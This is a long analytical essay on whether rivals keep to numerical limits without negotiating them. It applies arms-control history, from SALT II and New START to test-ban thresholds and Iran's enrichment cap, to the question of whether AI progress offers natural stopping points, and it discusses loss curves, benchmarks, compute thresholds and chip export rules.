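The new treaty, SALT II, had a ceiling of 2,400 on all long-range missiles and bombers, and a lower ceiling of 1,320 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later President Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan thought both SALT agreements were flawed, but in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986), he explained that he had decided not to undercut them, to create a better atmosphere for new negotiations.

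Both sides kept to the ceiling of 1,320, which neither had reached when they signed, for seven years. As the US air force fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, the navy dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines to stay under the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The higher ceiling, of 2,400 missiles and bombers, held less well. The Soviet Union had 2,504 when it signed, and because the treaty never took effect, it never cut them to 2,400. Washington accused it of rising above even 2,504.

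By the mid-1980s the lower ceiling had become harder to stay under. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, which criticized the treaty, estimated that the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying at least 1,320 warheads by 1991, and that the Soviet Union would lose about 558 missiles, only 112 of which had multiple warheads. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would stop observing the treaty, citing Soviet violations. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that a 131st B-52 with cruise missiles landed at a Texas air base that November, putting the United States over the limit.

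The excess was one launcher in 1,320. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, had advised that delaying the bomber until late in the year would carry no significant military penalty. The United States decided to drop the whole limit and gave six months' notice. If the problem with numbers were haggling, one would expect it to have quietly exceeded the limit by one bomber and then asked why it shouldn't add another.

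Other limits didn't collapse as a result. Moscow said it would keep to the ceilings for the time being. *National Security Decision Directive 260* records a US promise not to deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. The promise replaced a fixed number with parity, a version of the even split. A year after the bomber landed in Texas, the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range land-based missiles.

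### New START after it expired

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The figure of 1,550 had no special appeal beforehand. The two presidents had announced a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads in 2009, and their negotiators chose a number within it.

Verification of the ceiling broke down years before the ceiling expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, though he said that Russia would stay within the limits. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling.

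The American government reported with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that officials reached this judgement using satellites and other remote methods, without inspections.

An outsider can't reliably distinguish 1,550 warheads from 1,600. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 3 per cent over the ceiling of 1,550 even before counting bombers, yet they judge that Russia appears to remain below it.

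In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. Axios reported that the two sides had discussed an informal six-month understanding, which a Kremlin spokesman confirmed but American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and that he had reason to think the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that the United States had rejected Putin's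 offer, and called New START a bad deal.

It is less clear what the United States has done with its weapons. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Other accounts describe this only as an option. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Congress provided $62 million for reopening submarine launch tubes from March 2026, and expects the work to take months or years. In October, Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) was still arguing that the administration would be right to load more warheads onto missiles, which suggests that it had not yet done so on a significant scale.

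Diplomacy has made very little progress since. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia and its allies publicly regretted that the proposal to preserve the limits had failed. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any numerical limits. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

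If both countries are still under 1,550 warheads, their restraint is the closest thing in arms control to a tacit numerical limit. One side made a conditional promise, the other declined to make any, and neither sends data or admits inspectors. Nobody has to explain why the limit is 1,550 rather than 1,551, because 1,550 had already been the limit for 15 years.

But fewer than ten months had passed by late November, too little time to conclude much. Both countries had also planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the limits would continue. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but each boat would have to return to port, and the job would take many months. Bombers would be much quicker to load. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore reflect how long it takes to add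 warheads, rather than a decision not to add them.

The strong reading still holds, but only narrowly. It says that rivals will not find and keep a number unless they negotiate it, and these rivals had negotiated. The cases do more to weaken the reasoning behind it, which is that rivals can ask "why not a little more?" at every point on a scale. The SALT II ceiling lasted seven years without ever having legal force, although by that reasoning it should have started to slip soon after it was agreed.

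### Battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan accepted 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. American codebreakers read a telegram that allowed the Japanese delegates to settle for 60 per cent, and the American negotiators held out until they did. The Americans got this ratio by knowing how far Japan would retreat, as in Fearon's model, even though 5:5:3 looks like the sort of simple ratio that bargainers find by themselves.

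The treaty also limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to eight inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Few existing cruisers were that large, yet all five navies that signed were soon building ships at or near the maximum, so the limit became a target, as the credit card ceilings had.

Some ships exceeded their treaty limits. Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed nearly 12,000 tons, against a limit of 10,000, and the battleships it began in 1934 were more than 5,000 tons over their limit of 35,000. When one of the Zaras put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff could tell she was well over her declared weight, but Britain seems not to have made a public issue of it. Negotiators had carefully defined a ship's weight as its displacement when fully equipped for sea, excluding fuel and reserve boiler water. Even so, a rival could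 rarely check it without getting the ship into a dock.

The treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller total than Britain and the United States, not because of the overweight ships. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ceiling on total tonnage had lasted 14 years, during which navies scrapped or abandoned dozens of large ships. A ban on a class of ship could equally have failed because one party came to dislike the bargain.

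### A limit with a twofold error

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. It did not take effect until 1990, but both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime. They could count each other's missile silos from space, but they had to estimate the size of an underground explosion from the earthquake waves it produced.

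For the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists have used the formula m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. For Nevada a common formula is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the signal. A test in Kazakhstan at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would register about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would conclude that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

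Even with the right formula, an estimate in the 1980s could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Suppose that this range covers 95 per cent of errors and that the Soviet Union carried out twenty tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit. About half the estimates would be above the limit, and the largest would typically be around 290 kilotons. A country testing right at the limit would therefore probably produce a few alarming estimates.

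The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit on multiple occasions. In 1986 the CIA changed its method of estimating Soviet yields, which lowered its estimates by about 20 per cent. Two years later, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. Better measurement cut the possible error to about 30 per cent, and the governments added on-site measurement to the treaty before ratifying it.

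The limit survived these years of accusation partly because the negotiators had planned for mistakes by recording an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This made the limit less sharp but probably more durable, since neither government had to choose between ignoring a reading of 160 kilotons and abandoning the treaty.

### Iran's 3.67 per cent

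The 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. 3.67 is not a prominent number, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could measure enrichment accurately, and Iran kept to the limit for more than a year after the United States left the deal in May 2018.

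The parties also coped with small excesses. In 2016 inspectors twice found that Iran had slightly more than its permitted 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The larger excess was 0.9 tonnes. Iran sent the surplus abroad, and the deal stayed in force.

Iran's later breaches were deliberate. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile, and a week later it began enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It raised enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

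A numerical limit can use a scale that makes a rival look further from its goal than it is. In uranium enrichment, the early steps look small in percentage terms but take most of the work. If the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a country that has enriched uranium to 3.67 per cent has done about 64 per cent of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium. At 4.5 per cent enrichment the figure is about 69 per cent, at 20 per cent it is 90, and at 60 per cent it is 98.

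Iran raised its enrichment level in a few large steps, which it announced and presented as answers to American sanctions. This sequence is often described as salami tactics, but the steps were far larger than the tiny ones that Schelling's child takes into the water. Iran had enriched to 20 per cent before the deal, and 20 per cent is also the standard boundary between low and high enrichment. It later went to 60 per cent and stayed there for four years. Inspectors found particles at 83.7 per cent in 2023, which Iran called an accidental fluctuation, but Iran did not build up a stock at that level. Even without an agreed limit, Iran seems to have treated a few points on the scale as different from the rest.

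### Zero also has an edge

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small ones but disagreed about how small. The United States proposed a limit of about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, and France proposed a hundred tons or more. They resolved the disagreement by exempting none. This is good evidence for Schelling's view, since even governments with years to talk found it easier to agree on a total ban than on a threshold.

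But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, which leaves unclear what a limit of zero means. The United States reads the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under this reading, scientists may blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives in a "subcritical" experiment, in which each generation of atomic splitting is smaller than the last. Some atoms still split and release energy, so the limit is not zero energy. The limit is the point at which each generation is the same size as the last, which is a number on a continuum. From outside, an experiment just below this point looks almost the same as one just above it.

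An American intelligence chief said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. His energy secretary later said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 2023, responded by discussing preparations for full-scale tests. Kristensen and colleagues note that this would conflict with its earlier statements that it would not test unless the United States did.

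On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Yeaw later said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. China rejected the charge. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said the station had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but these data alone weren't enough to identify the cause. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more.

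By the Kazakhstan formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about five tons. But detonating a bomb in a large underground cavity can make the signal up to about seventy times weaker, so the event could also have been an explosion of several hundred tons. It could also have been something other than a nuclear explosion. The uncertainty is far larger than it was for the 150-kiloton limit. A limit of zero is much easier to choose than one of 150 kilotons, but compliance is harder to verify near the limit because the smallest violations produce the weakest seismic signals.

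### When numbers hold

Every numerical limit discussed here that held was explicitly negotiated. The negotiators agreed on what to count as well as on the number. New START, for example, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Two rivals who each chose 1,550 without negotiating might have meant different totals. This supports the earlier suspicion that tacit numerical limits fail mainly because the parties differ over what to count.

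Once a number and its counting rules exist, precedent can replace some of the law. Inspection matters less for objects that are large and easy to see. Satellites could verify the SALT ceilings because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide, but New START needed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile. Without inspectors, either side could probably hide a few extra warheads, but a country that already has over 1,500 gains little from another forty.

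The most important factor seems to be how much a country could gain before its rival noticed. Under New START, the hidden excess might be a few per cent of a force that could already destroy the other side. Under the 150-kiloton limit, it might have been 100 per cent, enough to test much larger warheads, and that limit led to years of accusations. In Iran's case, inspectors could detect tiny breaches, so the limit failed openly and for reasons other than hidden gains. When small excesses are worth little, governments can overlook them with little risk, as they did with the heavy water. A numerical limit may therefore survive a minor breach more easily than a limit like "no nuclear weapons", where even a minor breach would matter a great deal.

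None of these conditions helps once a party wants to leave the agreement. Japan in 1934, Reagan in 1986 and the United States in 2018 each rejected the bargain itself, and better measurement would not have changed their decisions.

In *The 700 Club* (2026), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis proposes a limit that would meet most of the conditions without a treaty. The United States, Russia and China would each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, New START's old ceiling. Satellites can count them, and no country would have to cut any, since the latest figures are 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China. Russia refused a similar informal pledge in late 2009, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors, but this pledge would need no inspectors. The three countries would still have to agree on what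 counts, because China has about 150 silos that may be empty. That dispute would make no practical difference yet, because even with a missile in every silo China would have about 642 launchers and could add nearly 60 more before reaching the limit.

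## Whether AI progress has natural breaks

If AI progress has natural breaks, rival developers might be able to stop at one without negotiating. Unlike missile launchers, which a satellite can count, AI ability doesn't come in whole units, and people often assume that it grows by degrees. If it does, a developer who stopped at any point would face the question "why not a little more?".

A break in AI progress could be a jump in a test score, a jump in what a system can do in the world, or a distinction that rivals would both recognise. Schelling's claim depends directly on only the third. Such a distinction can exist without either kind of jump, as the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does. Jumps could still help indirectly by giving rivals something to recognise.

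### Compute and prediction error

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers give it problems and reward good answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, which may be 10^25 or more for a large model.

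Researchers track pretraining with a measure called loss. Loss is the average of −log p across tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent.

Loss (L) falls smoothly as compute (C) grows, roughly following L = E + A·C^(−α). E is a floor that loss stays above however large C gets, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of what remains, so no point on the curve stands out as a place to stop.

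The formula assumes that developers keep using the same methods, which they don't. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is a sharp bend in the trend rather than a gap. Even at the faster rate, loss falls by only about 0.013 a month, and a developer could stop anywhere along the way.

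The bend may also have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data.

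Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best of those models.

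Compute isn't a reliable guide to ability either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. A company could therefore stay below a conspicuous round number of operations while its models became much more capable.

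### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20. The table also shows a 200-step task.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
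| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

A tester who marks each step would see accuracy rise from 90 to 99 per cent, which looks like modest progress, while one who marks only finished tasks would see success rise from 12 to 82 per cent. On the longer task, the second tester would see almost no success until the model was about 98 per cent accurate on each step, and then a steep rise.

The steep rise can be real. A proof with one false step isn't a proof, and a program with one bad line may not run, even if an examiner would give partial credit for either. In such cases, a smooth gain in accuracy produces a jump in what the model can do. The example understates the abilities of models that check their own work, since they can recover from a mistake.

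Other jumps depend on where the tester sets the pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an ability that grows smoothly with a model's scale s, as z = a log s + b, and a test that the model passes only if z is above a threshold τ. The result changes from fail to pass at τ, even though the ability keeps growing smoothly there. Rivals who wanted to use this jump as a limit would first have to agree on a pass mark, which is the kind of choice they were trying to avoid.

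### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the apparent jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of measure. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results on continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

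Later research has found some natural breaks. Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size and found that ability on certain tasks appeared only once loss fell below a particular point. This threshold remained when they used continuous measures, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). The study of small models found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes training runs that differ only in their random starting point but split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. Averaging many such runs gives a gradual curve that hides the jumps.

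*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have seen sharp changes on continuous measures and inside models during a single training run. So the premise that AI progress comes by degrees is roughly right for loss but not for every ability.

However, these breaks would be hard to use as limits. A rival usually can't see inside another company's training run. Researchers have also mostly found these breaks after a model has passed them, whereas armies can find a river on the map before they reach it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted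 which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated this length at about 110 minutes for o3 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

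As the example with 20 steps suggests, this growth could come from steady improvement. A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. One that is 99.5 per cent accurate has an even chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

A working day and a working week are prominent points on this scale. Rivals might well think of "nothing longer than a week" without conferring, but they would struggle to tell when a model had passed it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the older pace. METR has since added longer tasks, but the estimate still depends on which tasks it chooses.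 In METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, the lengths for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Equal distances on the scale don't represent equal gains either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model improving at a steady rate would therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 quickly but take much longer to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

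These scores are also a weaker guide to work outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with figures from inside two companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's latest tests also had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful.

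### From under 1 per cent to 100

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. That November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on an adapted one.

Eight months is very fast, but speed alone doesn't create a gap. A developer that can stop at 20, 21 or 22 per cent faces a continuum, even if it could pass through those levels quickly. A fast rise mainly gives rivals less time to form expectations about where each will stop.

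Large steps between models could help, though. Suppose scores jump from 1 to 63 per cent between one model and the next. If one company had a limit of 10 per cent in mind and its rival had 40, the same model would be the first to cross both limits. The companies wouldn't have to agree on the number, because no model would fall between their limits. A developer could still choose to build one that did, so this works only while both prefer to advance in large steps.

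They would also need to agree on how to test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier model's scores under several settings. On the standard setup, which preserved only the notes the model selected, it scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, which preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored as high as 99.9 per cent. The same model would therefore have been below a 50 per cent limit in some of these tests and above it in others.

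It is unclear how large a change these scores represent outside the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a critic of claims that AI is close to general intelligence, called the result impressive but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### New methods, proofs and automated research

A new training method is the clearest candidate for a real break. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best models' capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. But the faster progress came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. If one rival reaches a break a year before another, the two will probably want different limits during that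 year.

Mathematics has sharper events, because a famous problem stays open until somebody solves it, and then everyone in the field knows. gw mentions that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof like this is a real achievement and easy to recognise, even if the model that found it was only slightly better than one that failed. But it works poorly as a limit, because a developer may not know that its model can solve a problem until the model has done so.

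The most consequential break would come if AI took over AI research, since better models could then build their own successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast relies partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

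nostalgebraist doubts that explanation, because Anthropic's acceleration looks like the one OpenAI had in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed but thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

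Even if Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could approach this point gradually. It might do half of a company's research one year and nine tenths the next, and an outsider couldn't easily tell when the company would rather do without its human staff. The break would have enormous effects, but it wouldn't give rivals a visible line.

### Distinctions without a jump

Rivals might instead recognise a limit that doesn't depend on test scores. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid AI improving itself repeatedly without human oversight. "No AI research without a human in charge" resembles "no gas" because it rules out a whole class of activity. But rivals could dispute what counts as being in charge. A company could start with researchers who read every experiment before approving it, then gradually reduce the time they spend on each decision until they approve a thousand a day without reading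 them and are in charge only in name.

Researchers at competing companies in the United States and China could try Schelling's prize puzzle with limits on AI instead of nuclear weapons, to find out whether rivals share any such line. If most of the researchers wrote down the same limit, it would be a focal point, even if the systems on either side of it scored the same.

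## Limits on AI in force and proposed

Governments and companies have set some limits on AI, both by number and by kind. Most of these are laws, company policies or unsigned drafts rather than tacit bargains, so they can't show whether two rivals would find the same limit by themselves. They can still show how people respond to an existing limit, such as by moving it, designing their products around it, or arguing about what it means.

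### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which duties or bans apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold therefore roughly marks the frontier in 2023, when legislators agreed on it, rather than a point at which anyone had found that models become dangerous.

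President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher figure, 10^26 operations. Developers had to report to the government on any model that used more than that, which was more than any model was known to have used. The order let the commerce secretary replace the number later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other rules used the same number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that it also appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that Biden's officials issued that month and Trump's withdrew in May. California used it in its frontier AI law of September 2025, and New York used it a few months later.

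The state legislators could have chosen 3 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. They apparently preferred a number that people in the field already had in mind, even though the order it came from was no longer in force. This supports the weak reading of Schelling's claim, since precedent and roundness were enough to make one point on a scale stand out.

Legislators and regulators have mostly set computation thresholds at powers of ten, so moving a threshold by one step can mean a tenfold change. In 2025 the Commission consulted on how much training computation should mark out a general-purpose model, a category that carries lighter duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the draft suggested 10^22 operations. Within a few months the Commission had raised the figure to 10^23, in a single step that every affected company could see.

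### Which way to move the number

The main EU threshold, 10^25 operations, has not changed, although many people want it to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The threshold was meant for a handful of leading models but will soon cover many more. The number of models above the American threshold, 10^26 operations, is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the first was Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

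The legislators expected this, and in *Recital 111* of the Act they called 10^25 an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved. *Article 51* makes the Commission responsible for amending it. France and Germany pressed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the figure in force.

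Part of the difficulty is that the number has two possible purposes. The Commission should raise it as the frontier advances if it is meant to single out the most advanced models, but lower it if it is meant to single out dangerous ones, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between about 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 a year from now.

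People disagree about what the threshold is for, and a company and a safety campaigner who both call it outdated may want to move it in opposite directions. Nobody is asking for a small change, such as to 1.1 × 10^25, though Schelling's argument would lead one to expect such requests.

### Ways around a compute threshold

Ansari lists four ways to build a very capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more computation when running the model. The last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the thresholds in Ansari's comparison includes the computation used to run a model.

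Most modified models also fall outside these rules. Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of that amount. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

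A threshold can also miss leading models even when nobody is trying to avoid it. A rule based only on 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Compute limits are also hard for outsiders to check, because developers often don't publish how many operations they used. When a company gives no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, even though the law uses compute as a stand-in for ability in the first place.

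None of this has yet caused a crisis, probably because the consequences of crossing the EU's threshold are so mild. A company that crosses it has to do more testing and paperwork, but can still sell the model. It can also argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, and the Commission will consider the argument. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover, so the penalties for ignoring the duties have increased. A ban at the same threshold would give companies much more reason to train models to just below it.

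### Chips built to fit the rules

American limits on chip exports show what happens when staying below a number is worth billions of dollars. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, defined as those with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's A100 chip met both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

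| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,840 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 4,800 |

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800 followed in 2023. Its processing performance was more than three times the limit, but it was legal to export because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Slow links hinder training one model across thousands of chips, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

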